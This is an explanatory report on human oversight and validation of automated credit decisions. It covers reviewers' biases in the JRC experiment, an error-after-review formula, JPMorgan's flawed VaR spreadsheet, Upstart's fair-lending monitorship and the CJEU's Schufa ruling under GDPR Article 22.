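A developer might also label all 300 high-side refusals "defaulted" because their real outcomes are unknown, which would build the reviewers' errors into the new model. If only 15 would have defaulted, 285 of the labels are wrong. The new model gives similar applicants lower scores, so staff refuse them without overriding it. The override rate falls, and the bank may take this as a sign that the model has improved.

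Reviewers can also share a bias, and more of their labels would only reinforce it. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that evaluators on a micro-lending platform favoured women, partly out of preference and partly because of their beliefs about borrowers.

Overrides can affect even a model trained only on repayments, because its inputs may include past credit decisions. Costello and colleagues worried that when a supplier raised a customer's credit line, Credit2B might count the larger line as a favorable sign and raise the customer's next score, so they relied mainly on Experian's scores. A bank whose model uses existing credit limits can guard against this problem by storing both the limit the model recommended and the one staff chose.

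## An experiment with bank staff reviewing biased recommendations

The trade-credit suppliers improved on a model partly because they had information it lacked. Regulators also expect reviewers to protect customers when a model is biased. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, notes that people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard against algorithmic bias. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, tested that safeguard with bank and human resources (HR) staff in Germany and Italy. The staff often ignored the AI's advice, but it still shifted their choices towards the AI's bias.

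### Choosing between borrowers

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment conducted in the summer of 2023 with 705 people who worked in banking and 706 who worked in HR.

The borrowers were 528 members of the public whom the researchers had asked what they would do with a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30. The loan would grow to 300 points, and the borrower could return any amount from zero to 300. On average, they returned 108. Everyone could afford to repay, so the task measured honesty or generosity more than credit risk.

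Each banker saw 12 pairs of these borrowers and chose one from each pair. The screen showed gender, age, nationality, education, income and an "interview" score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and confidence. The banker then received whatever one of the chosen borrowers repaid. HR staff chose from the same 528 people but hired them to add up numbers, and earned more if the people they hired got more sums right.

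Before choosing, all staff stated how much each detail mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. This let the researchers compare the staff's choices with their stated preferences.

### The fair and discriminatory versions

The researchers trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the 528 people's results. The discriminatory version used gender and nationality, and the fair version left them out. They had first tried keeping both details and reweighting the training data, but could not protect against both biases at once. Leaving out gender and nationality reduced the lending model's accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%.

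The table shows which borrowers each lending model favoured, with the importance of each detail in brackets.

| Detail | Discriminatory AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men (high) | Not used |
| Nationality | Germans (low) | Not used |
| Age | 18–34 (medium) | 18–34 (low) |
| Income | High (medium) | High (high) |
| Education | Mid-level (medium) | Mid-level (low) |
| Interview | Good (low) | Good (low) |

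Of the bankers, 241 had the discriminatory AI, 239 had the fair one and 225 had none. Those with an AI saw its grade for each detail and its overall grade for each borrower. The researchers told them which version they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They were all free to ignore the grades.

### Lending and hiring results

| | Discriminatory AI | Fair AI | No AI |
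|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid by chosen borrowers | 109.8 | 107.2 | 109.1 |
| Lending: points if staff had followed the AI | 119.8 | 114.9 | – |
| Hiring: correct sums by chosen applicants | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Hiring: correct sums if staff had followed the AI | 64.8 | 61.2 | – |

Bankers did no better with an AI than without one, and did about as well as if they had picked borrowers at random. Following the discriminatory AI would have earned them another 10 points, or 43 cents. Even this gain may be overstated, because the researchers trained the models on the same people the bankers were choosing between.

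Bankers working without an AI showed no bias by gender, nationality or age, and gave more weight to income than HR staff did. In the combined sample, staff without an AI favoured women, so this preference must have come mainly from hiring decisions.

Bankers also said they relied on the AI less than HR staff did. Neither group rated the fair AI as fairer than the discriminatory one, although the researchers had explained the difference. People who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to follow it, so a bank can't find out how well its review works just by asking the reviewers.

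### The effect on discrimination

In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, staff followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher, staff chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers report the AI's effect on discrimination only for bankers and HR staff combined.

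The discriminatory AI still influenced the staff. When staff without an AI chose between a man and a woman, they picked the woman about 54% of the time, after adjustment for other details. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared. The discriminatory AI also moved choices towards men, but the report's summary and detailed results differ on how far. The summary describes a new bias against women, while the detailed results describe a smaller bias against men overall and a bias against women among male staff.

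The discriminatory AI also made staff less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI ignored nationality, but German staff who used it remained biased against Italians.

The researchers had worried that even a fair AI might help people discriminate more precisely. For example, a manager might hire a woman over a man only if she seems at least two points better. If an accurate AI rates the woman 7 and the man 6, the man gets the job. Without the AI, the manager might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The experiment found no sign of this effect, since people's stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

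Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that staff overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because among staff without an AI, the applicants' details and the staff's own characteristics and preferences explained only about 4% of the variation in choices. Many overrides may therefore have been guesswork. Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the main problem as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

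### Interviews and workshops

The researchers interviewed 13 participants for an hour each. One of their tables shows four bankers among them, and another shows nine. The participants thought aloud as they chose between applicants, and then learned how the AI had graded those applicants.

Interviewees generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. One said that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". An underwriter who thinks this way may not see a biased but profitable recommendation as an error. Interviewees were happy for AI to process data but trusted it less with important decisions. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override it.

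Seven of the participants, all Italian, joined follow-up workshops. The finance group said they would trust an AI more if they could check later whether its advice had been right, which the experiment did not let them do. The researchers also held workshops with AI-fairness experts and EU policymakers. They recommend that organisations check both the model and the final decisions for bias, and ask staff to justify overrides, but did not test either measure.

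### Twelve choices and a working week

The researchers excluded bankers who took more than 44 minutes, so the experiment can't show how people behave after months of mostly correct advice. If a model makes one error in 200 cases and an underwriter reviews 40 cases a day, an error comes up about once a week.

The task also left out much of an underwriter's job. A bank can refuse both applicants, and its staff talk to customers and answer to managers. The bankers in the experiment had only a few euros at stake. Of the 1,512 people who entered the bankers' survey, 558 failed comprehension questions about the task, so the results come from a selected group.

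Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reported in June that bank leaders were starting to worry about "automation complacency", in which bored staff miss mistakes by models that are usually right. In October, Campbell (2026), in *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'*, reported that bank leaders and academics were warning of AI's threat to banks' culture and governance. They cited research in which AI programs reinforced bad decisions and reduced diversity of thought. These warnings don't measure how many errors bank reviewers miss.

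### Errors left after review

One formula covers both too much trust and too little. Let *e* be the share of cases that the model gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of right answers that they wrongly change. The error rate after review is:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose a model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers catch 40% of its errors but wrongly change 2% of its right answers. They correct 20 errors but turn 19 of the 950 right answers into wrong ones. The bank still has 49 wrong decisions, so reviewing all 1,000 cases has barely helped.

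| Change | *e* | *d* | *f* | Error after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 40% | 2% | 4.90% |
| Reviewers catch more errors | 5% | 60% | 2% | 3.90% |
| Reviewers change fewer right answers | 5% | 40% | 1% | 3.95% |
| Both | 5% | 60% | 1% | 2.95% |
| Better model, same reviewers | 2.5% | 40% | 2% | 3.45% |

In the last row, review increases errors, because the model alone would be wrong only 2.5% of the time. Review reduces errors only if *d* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*)/*e*. If reviewers wrongly change 2% of right answers, they must catch more than 38% of errors when the model is wrong 5% of the time, and more than 78% when it is wrong 2.5% of the time. A bank that improves its model should therefore reconsider which cases to review.

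Suppose 30 of the original 50 errors are among 200 borderline applications. If staff reviewed only those 200, they would correct 12 errors and add about three. This would leave about 41 wrong decisions and take a fifth of the work. It assumes that reviewers do as well on borderline cases as on others. The fraud analysts did poorly on payments where the model was unsure, although HIIG, a German internet research institute, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous lending cases.

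The JRC's participants overrode the AI so often that *f* would be very high. If reviewers followed 55% of recommendations whether or not they were right, they would catch 45% of the errors but also change 45% of the right answers. With a model that was wrong 5% of the time, the final decisions would be wrong 45.5% of the time.

The formula counts every error equally, but a lender would not, because at the invented bank a good loan earns $600 and a bad one loses $5,400. If the 20 corrected errors were bad loans and the 19 new errors were refusals of good customers, review would save $96,600 before staff costs. If the corrected errors were instead refusals of good customers and the new errors were bad loans, the bank would lose $90,600 before staff costs.

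### How reviewers miss errors or add them

Automation bias, which the EU AI Act names, lowers *d*. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias accounted for almost half of their remaining mistakes. The bias may arise partly because people feel less responsible when they follow an algorithm. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may not feel guilty about following a biased algorithm, because they treat it as an authority responsible for the result.

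Boredom also lowers *d*, and the problem grows as the model improves. An underwriter who has just agreed with 199 correct recommendations has little reason to open the payslips for the 200th.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. An underwriter might have approved the customer with 634 points based on the file alone, but after seeing the score may look for reasons to refuse in the same file. The JRC experiment can't isolate this effect, because staff saw the grades and the applicants' details together.

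Reviewers' own biases can lower *d* and raise *f* at the same time. A reviewer who prefers Germans might correct the model's mistakes about German applicants, ignore its mistakes about Italians, and refuse some Italians whom the model was right to approve. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite a study of police officers whose decisions to follow AI advice depended on whether it matched their own judgement.

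Time targets encourage staff to accept the system's recommendations. An underwriter who must finish 40 files in eight hours has an average of 12 minutes for each. Accepting a recommendation might take two minutes, while overriding it means checking documents and writing down a reason. The Chinese loan officers added less value at peak hours, but the JRC did not set time targets for its participants.

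### Remedies and where researchers tested them

| Remedy | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the score | Bank loan committees in Colombia | Slightly more decisions reached, similar default rates |
| Several ratings instead of one score | People making hiring decisions | Helped |
| Stressing the reviewer's responsibility | People making hiring decisions | Did not help |
| Adjusting the model after studying its errors | Clinicians | Fewer opportunities for automation bias |

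Only the first of these tests involved bank staff. The Colombian committees almost never changed their provisional decisions, so deciding before seeing the score seems to protect people from anchoring, but it may also stop them from using the score to correct their own mistakes. The trial did not measure how many of the score's errors the committees caught.

Showing several ratings may not be enough in lending. Bankers in the JRC's experiment saw a grade for every detail, but they chose no better than bankers without an AI.

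None of these studies tested planted errors, staff rotation or training. The JRC suggests bias training, but its results give some reason to doubt that it would work. Staff knew that the discriminatory AI took gender and nationality into account, yet they followed it as often as the fair one. Training that lets people practise finding errors might work better than a warning, but a bank would have to test this.

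To plant errors, a bank would add test files with known answers to the queue, such as an application in which the typed income contradicts the payslip. A hundred of these would be enough to measure *d* to within about 10 percentage points. If *f* is about 2%, the bank would need about 750 files with correct recommendations to measure it to within one percentage point.

Planted errors could also reduce boredom. If a model makes five errors in 1,000 cases and the bank adds 20 planted ones, reviewers will see an error about once in 41 files instead of once in 200. However, reviewers may learn to recognise the planted files, which would make their review look better than it is.

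A bank could use the same files to test rotation. It could randomly assign some underwriters to switch tasks every two hours and compare how many planted errors they catch with the number caught by colleagues who review all day.

Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, argues against relying on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. Suppose a bank's reviewers catch 30% of planted errors and wrongly change 2% of correct answers. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, their review would raise the error rate to 5.4%. Where the law allows it, the bank would make fewer mistakes by leaving those cases to the model.

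## Independent validation at JPMorgan and Upstart

When a bank leaves more decisions to a model, more depends on the people who test the model before the bank uses it. In 2012, JPMorgan adopted a risk model that ran on spreadsheets its own reviewers had called "error prone", and the model understated the risk of trades that lost about $6.2 billion. Upstart, whose lending model many US banks use, let an outside law firm test it for discrimination between 2020 and 2024, but declined to follow one of the firm's key recommendations.

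### A new measure of risk at JPMorgan

Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a given period, leaving out the worst outcomes. If the one-day VaR at 95% confidence is $100 million, the bank should lose more than that on about one trading day in 20. The figure says nothing about how bad that day could be. The simplest version assumes that gains and losses follow a bell curve:

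VaR = 1.645 × *σ* × *V*

Here *V* is the portfolio's value and *σ* is its volatility, the typical size of its daily percentage changes. A $10 billion portfolio with a volatility of 0.6% has a VaR of about $99 million.

Banks set VaR limits for their traders. Traders who exceed the limit have to shrink their positions unless they can get a higher limit or a lower VaR estimate. In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which managed the bank's own investments, was over its limit because of a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers default. Common Dreams' *Report Reveals JP Morgan Lying Scheming Rogue Trader Quelle Surprise* (2013) quotes a US Senate subcommittee's finding that the bank largely ignored such breaches or ended them by raising the limit. Analysts in the office decided that the existing model was too cautious, and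 the bank "hurriedly adopted" another in late January. The office also wanted to reduce the capital it had to hold against the trades, according to *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit*.

The developer built the new model at the portfolio manager's request and then ran it himself, according to the Senate findings quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. Someone had to upload key trading data by hand every day.

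An internal group at JPMorgan reviewed the model, noticed the spreadsheets and called the process "error prone", according to the bank's own task-force inquiry, as reported by the finance magazine CFO. A risk committee approved the model, but the bank never upgraded its systems to automate the calculation. The investment office had a new chief risk officer and a risk committee that seldom met, and some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office.

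### The formula error and the loss

Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that a mistake in one of the spreadsheet formulas lowered VaR. The formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, according to Forensic Legibility, an anonymous website of case studies. Suppose a rate rises from 100 to 110. Dividing the change by the average gives 10/105, or 9.5%, while dividing by the sum gives 10/210, or 4.8%. The mistake halves every change and therefore the volatility. In the example above, VaR would fall from $99 million to $49 million.

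JPMorgan's reported VaR for the portfolio fell by 50% overnight when the bank switched to the new model. Part of the fall presumably came from the new method, since the analysts had wanted a less cautious one. Correct arithmetic would not have made the model safe either. Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* points out that credit derivatives do not follow a bell curve. The head of the office described one day's loss as an eight-standard-deviation event, which on a bell curve should happen once in several trillion years.

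The trades caused the loss, but the lower VaR let the traders keep positions they would have been under pressure to cut with the old model. Another of the bank's risk models had indicated possible losses of $6.3 billion, very close to the final figure.

JPMorgan dropped the new model in May 2012 and returned to the old one, which its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, considered "more adequate" (Institutional Investor, *J.P. Morgan's Trading Debacle*). By April 2013, it was using at least its fourth model for these trades since January 2012 (Better Markets, *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*, 2013). The OCC, the bank's main regulator, called the way JPMorgan had introduced the January model "shocking". The Senate report criticised the OCC too, for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades (Los Angeles Times, 2013).

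JPMorgan's model was a conventional calculation, not machine learning, and a reviewer could have found the mistake by working through one line with a calculator. The people the model was supposed to restrain had asked for it, and the bank approved it before fixing a known weakness. The same failures would be just as harmful with a machine-learning model, and harder to spot.

A test on past data might also have exposed the problem. Over 100 trading days, losses should exceed a correct 95% VaR about five times. If a mistake halves the VaR and losses follow a bell curve, they will exceed it about 21 times. Ten days would be too few to show the mistake reliably, because the expected counts are only 0.5 and 2. A reviewer with little time therefore needs to run the new model on older positions instead of waiting for new results.

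### The outside review of Upstart

Upstart (2024) told US regulators that more than 100 banks and credit unions have used its models. Its main model uses machine learning to predict whether borrowers will default or repay early, and the inputs include where an applicant went to college. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued in a study that Upstart charged people more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students, but Upstart disputed this.

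The group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, then agreed with Upstart that the law firm Relman Colfax would test the model. The firm worked with two analytics companies. Its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes the changes that Upstart made before testing began. Upstart started grouping colleges by graduates' later income instead of students' admission test scores. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial minority.

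If graduates of minority-serving colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000, a minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average. Upstart would therefore treat it like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000. Relman Colfax tested only the changed model, so its results don't show whether these changes helped.

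### The adverse impact ratio

Relman Colfax measured differences in approvals with the adverse impact ratio (AIR):

AIR = approval rate of the protected group / approval rate of the comparison group

If a lender approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 480 of 1,000 Black applicants, the AIR is 0.48/0.60, or 0.80. A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates. US employment regulators have long used 0.80 as a rule of thumb, but Relman Colfax chose a stricter threshold of 0.90 because developers can adjust an automated model and measure the effects fairly precisely. To reach 0.90, the lender in the example would have to approve at least 540 Black applicants. Relman Colfax also required the difference to be statistically significant, since a low ratio in a small group could be due to chance.

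The adverse impact ratio (AIR) does not adjust for income, debts or credit history. Relman Colfax left these out deliberately, because a lender may be able to replace one predictor of default with another that is equally accurate and does less harm to one group. A low AIR is therefore a reason to look for a better model, but it does not prove illegal discrimination.

Upstart did not know its applicants' race, so the calculation relied on estimates from their surnames and addresses. Someone with a 50% estimated chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half a person in each group.

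For Black applicants, the AIR was below 0.90 in early 2021 and again in early 2022. The exact ratio is confidential. The later figures also showed lower approval rates for women and Hispanic applicants, but their AIRs were above the threshold, and differences in interest rates were too small to trigger a search for alternatives. The reviewers found no sign that any single input acted as a proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but they could not rule out that several inputs did so in combination.

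A threshold also helps when an alternative model affects groups differently. In one of Relman Colfax's hypothetical examples, a new model raises the adverse impact ratio (AIR) for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers it for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A lender that refused to let any group's ratio fall would have to reject the model. With the 0.90 threshold, it could accept the small drop for women to get the large improvement for Black applicants.

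### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The reviewers built a copy of Upstart's core model and trained many versions of it, each with a different set of inputs. They also adjusted each version's training settings, then measured its accuracy and its effect on each group. Relman Colfax's third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), concentrates on two alternatives. Upstart keeps its measure of error secret, so the table gives only the difference in error between each alternative and the existing model, in points.

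| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| AIR for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Lenders' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart would have earned more fees with either alternative, while the banks and investors who fund the loans would have earned less. But the profit estimates favour the existing model because they assume it predicts every borrower's risk correctly, although it seemed to overestimate defaults. Model 2 identified borrowers who would default as well as the existing model did. Model 4 missed more of them but wrongly flagged fewer borrowers who would repay.

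Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was complete. The firm therefore asked Upstart to run the same kind of search on future versions and to adopt an alternative if its error fell within the existing model's normal range.

### How much accuracy to give up

Upstart and Relman Colfax could not agree on how to judge whether an alternative model was accurate enough. The invented figures below show why they could reach opposite conclusions from the same results. Each model predicts repayments for five sets of loans, and lower numbers mean less error.

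| Test set | Existing model | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 985 | 5 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| 3 | 1,020 | 1,026 | 6 |
| 4 | 990 | 994 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,010 | 1,015 | 5 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |

Relman Colfax's method uses the variation in the existing model's results. The standard error of their average is about 7 points, so the model's normal range is 993 to 1,007. The alternative's average of 1,005 is inside this range, so the lender should adopt it if it reduces the disparity. Upstart's method instead uses the differences between the two models' results. These average 5 points with a standard error of 0.3, so the alternative is clearly less accurate and Upstart could reject it.

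Upstart argued that Relman Colfax's method was statistically unsound and would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. Upstart's business depends on accurate predictions, because lenders and investors may take their money elsewhere if loans do worse than expected. Relman Colfax replied that developers build the existing model to score as well as possible on the chosen measure, so an alternative will usually score slightly worse. If a lender accepts only alternatives that score equally well, it will rarely adopt any, and testing could become "window-dressing".

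Upstart's method is the better test of which model is more accurate. It compares both models on the same sets of loans, which removes the variation caused by some sets being harder to predict than others. But a clear difference in accuracy may still be too small to matter to a lender. Relman Colfax's range doesn't directly measure whether a difference matters either, since its width depends on how the reviewers run the test. The range was 10 points either side of the average with five test sets, and would have been about 5 points either side with 15. Model 2 would only just have fallen within that narrower range.

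A lender could avoid the problem by deciding in advance how much accuracy or profit it is willing to lose. Some lenders already do this, for example by allowing a standard accuracy measure to drop by up to 5%. A lender that keeps using a model until its accuracy has fallen by 5% can't easily argue that a 2% drop makes a fairer model unusable.

The argument also depended on how a court would apply disparate-impact law. Relman Colfax thought a court might well require a lender to adopt an alternative such as Model 2, but accepted that it could side with Upstart. The CFPB's 2026 rule has since weakened the federal case for requiring such a change in most consumer lending.

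Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It now tests for disparities before every model update and searches for alternatives when the AIR is below 0.90. It said its own approach could substantially reduce disparities, but Relman Colfax did not verify this. When the review ended in March 2024, an Upstart executive welcomed the finding that the model did not "include variables that implicate race", according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024). The reviewers' finding was narrower, because they could not test combinations of variables.

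### What the reviewers could see and change

The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) with Upstart and the Student Borrower Protection Center gave the firm reviewing Upstart several protections that JPMorgan's staff lacked. Upstart paid the firm, but the fee could not depend on the findings, and Upstart needed good cause to dismiss the firm.

| | JPMorgan | Upstart |
|---|---|---|
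| Expertise | Internal model reviewers, with a new chief risk officer | Fair-lending lawyers and data specialists |
| Independence | Some risk managers felt unable to challenge the office | Outside firm with the final say on its reports |
| Access | Model and spreadsheets inside the same bank | Loan data and model details, with limits on source code |
| Power | Known weakness did not stop approval | Could recommend changes but not enforce them |

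Upstart had promised to adopt the reviewers' recommendations, but neither advocacy group could sue to enforce the promise. If Upstart broke it, the groups could end the agreement and regain their right to sue over discrimination. That gave Upstart some reason to cooperate, but it didn't settle the argument over accuracy.

Greater independence would have helped at JPMorgan, but the reviewers also needed a way to make the bank act on what they had found. For example, they could have approved the model for 60 days and required the bank to return to the old one if it had not automated the spreadsheets by then. At Upstart, the parties could have agreed on an acceptable loss of accuracy before anyone knew which alternative models would stay within that limit.

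### Why machine-learning models are harder to validate

Unlike a scorecard, a machine-learning model may use an input differently depending on the values of the others. For example, a short time in a job might lower the score only of applicants with high debts, which a test of job length alone could miss. A model with 100 inputs has 4,950 possible pairs, and it may also combine three or more. Choosing which inputs to remove is no simpler, because even 30 inputs can form more than a billion different selections. Relman Colfax therefore used a search program to decide which selections to try.

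Explanations of a model's decisions give a validator only a rough guide. Some programs explain a decision by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one applicant. The formula might correctly show that a short time in the job lowered the score of an applicant with high debts, but be wrong for an applicant with low debts. To check an explanation, the validator can change the applicant's time in the job, rerun the model and see whether the score moves as the explanation implies, then repeat the test for applicants with different debts.

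Frequent retraining can make a validation outdated before it is finished, as happened with Upstart's update. A bank can partly address this by validating the retraining process and requiring every new version to pass the same tests. According to a 2020 CFPB letter, the agency had also asked Upstart to report significant changes before making them.

Relman Colfax found that the safeguards for confidential data also made testing much slower than an internal review would have been. Upstart did not have to hand over source code or other sensitive details beyond what the reviewers reasonably needed. The reviewers tested ideas on their copy of the model, and the plan was to retrain any promising alternative inside Upstart's own systems to check that the result held. The public reports leave out the model's error rate and exact adverse impact ratios, so a bank that uses Upstart could not rely on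 the reports in place of its own validation.

### Challenger models and later data

A challenger is a second model that does the same job as the one under review. A validator might run both on 10,000 applications and find that they agree on 9,600. The validator would examine the other 400 first, since at least one model must be wrong about each.

Upstart uses a similar comparison to decide on updates. It first retrains its existing model on the newest data, so that the new version doesn't perform better just because it was trained on more recent loans. It then compares the two models at least 15 times on loans left out of training. It usually requires a statistically significant improvement of at least one point, because smaller gains don't justify an update.

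These comparisons use loans from the same period as the training data, but the economy may change after the bank starts using the model. Validators therefore also test models on later loans. Relman Colfax trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans from before December 2018. On other loans from 2014 to 2018, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better on two of five groups of loans.

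This supports the argument that a small loss of accuracy in testing may not last. However, the reviewers chose the alternative's inputs using data up to early 2021, which included the loans in the later test, so the alternative may have looked better than it would have at the time. The test also covers only one quarter.

Neither method solves the problem of selective labels. Upstart's data contained no repayment records for people it had refused. If its earlier models led it to refuse reliable borrowers, a challenger model trained on the same loans may repeat the mistake, and repayment records from later loans will not reveal it.

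### The cost of review and the use of AI

The Upstart agreement gives some idea of what a thorough review costs. It capped fees and expenses at $1.75 million for three firms to review one company's lending model, and if costs passed $600,000 in the first year, the parties had to discuss ways to reduce them. Under the same cap, reviewing 200 models would cost a bank up to $350 million, so it would have to save such reviews for the models that could do the most damage. Internal reviews should cost less because the staff already have access to the data.

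AI can do some of the searching. Upstart said it had deployed a method based on adversarial debiasing, an existing technique in which a second model checks the first for disparities and provides feedback to reduce them. Upstart considers the method effective and efficient, but Relman Colfax did not check its results. Citing the cost, Upstart planned to use the method mainly when the AIR fell below 0.80. Relman Colfax wanted Upstart to use it whenever the AIR was below 0.90.

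A second model can try far more combinations than a person, but people still have to choose its goal and data, and decide how much accuracy a lender should give up to approve more Black applicants. If the second model relies on the same estimates of applicants' race as the first, or the same records of approved borrowers, it can miss the same problems.

Before relying on an AI validator, a bank could test it by planting known faults in copies of the bank's models, such as a formula that divides by a sum instead of an average, and counting how many it finds. If the validator found eight out of ten, its true detection rate for faults of that kind could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so the bank would need to plant many more to estimate the rate more precisely. People would still have to look for kinds of fault that nobody had thought to plant.

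## The Schufa ruling on automated credit decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions made without human involvement. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a credit bureau can make such a decision by calculating a score, even if a bank sends the refusal letter.

### A refused loan

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers. Schufa, the German credit bureau, had given the lender negative information about her. OQ asked Schufa what data it held on her and told it to delete entries that she said were wrong. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), Schufa told her her credit score and outlined its method, but refused on grounds of trade secrecy to reveal which details it had used and how it had weighted them.

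Schufa also argued that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse the loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score is too low.

### What Article 22 restricts

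Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The CJEU treats the article as a ban, so a lender can break it even if no customer objects. There are exceptions if:

- the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the customer
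- EU or national law authorises it and protects the customer's rights
- the customer has explicitly consented.

A bank may refuse loans automatically if one of these exceptions applies, but it must let the customer give their own view, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

### When a score is a decision

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. Schufa's software calculated scores automatically, and a score that nearly always leads to refusal has a serious effect on the applicant. The court concluded that a bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly".

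The court was also concerned that OQ might otherwise be unable to get an explanation from anyone. If the bank alone had made a decision, Schufa would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally does not know how Schufa calculated it. The lawyer Ruth Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that Schufa now has to comply with Article 22 too.

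The CJEU did not decide whether Schufa had broken the law. German law at the time regulated how companies used scores, and the Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough to authorise a bureau to produce them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

Under the ruling, whether a credit score counts as a decision depends on how lenders use it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that the Schufa score counted as one because of the Wiesbaden court's factual finding about refusals. The CJEU did not set a refusal rate above which a score becomes a decision. If one bank refuses 97% of low-scoring applicants and another refuses 60%, the same score might be a decision for the first bank's applicants but not for the second's. Schufa may not know how each bank uses the score.

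The bureau's score and the bank's refusal need to be checked separately to see whether each is an automated decision under the GDPR. At the German bank whose officers repeatedly changed applicants' figures, a poor Schufa score would not always have led to refusal, because it was only one part of the rating. But officers could not override the bank's own cutoff, so its refusals would count as fully automated even though the officers entered the data.

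Authorities have since applied the same reasoning outside banking. In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority found that the credit agency KSV1870 had made prohibited automated decisions when it scored an energy supplier's customers, PPC Land reported.

### When a human signature is enough

The EU's data protection authorities set out a test for human involvement in guidelines that they finalised in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A token gesture does not count. A bank could check a loan refusal in these steps:

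1. **Timing.** Did a person consider the case before the refusal took effect? If someone looks at it only after a complaint, the original decision was still automated.
2. **Authority.** Could that person have approved the loan? A reviewer whose manager blocks every override has no real authority.
3. **Competence.** Did the person know how to read the file and what the score might miss?
4. **Evidence.** Did the person have the payslips and account history as well as the score, and enough time to consider them?
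5. **The bureau's score.** Does a low score from a bureau still lead to refusal in almost every case? If so, the score may be an automated decision by the bureau even if the bank's reviewer did everything properly.

Consider three invented lenders that each receive 1,000 applications and buy the same bureau's scores. The scores point to refusal in 300 cases.

| | Always follows the score | Reviews refusals | Weighs the whole file |
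|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a person handles | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Authority | Can only confirm | Can approve | Can approve or refuse |
| Competence | No lending training | Trained underwriter | Trained underwriter |
| Evidence considered | Score | Score and documents | Score and documents |
| Low-scoring applicants approved | 0 | 45 | 120 |
| Bank's decisions that are fully automated | All 1,000 | The 700 approvals | None |

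If a lender always follows the credit score, its decisions are automated even when an employee signs them. The credit bureau's scoring is also an automated decision, because every low score leads to a refusal.

The lender that reviews refusals has probably taken them outside Article 22, but it needs an exception for its automatic approvals, which have legal effects because they create contracts. Approved customers have less reason to complain, although those charged a high interest rate might. It is less clear whether Article 22 covers the bureau's score, because the lender still refuses 255 of the 300 low-scoring applicants (85%) and the CJEU has not said whether that share is high enough.

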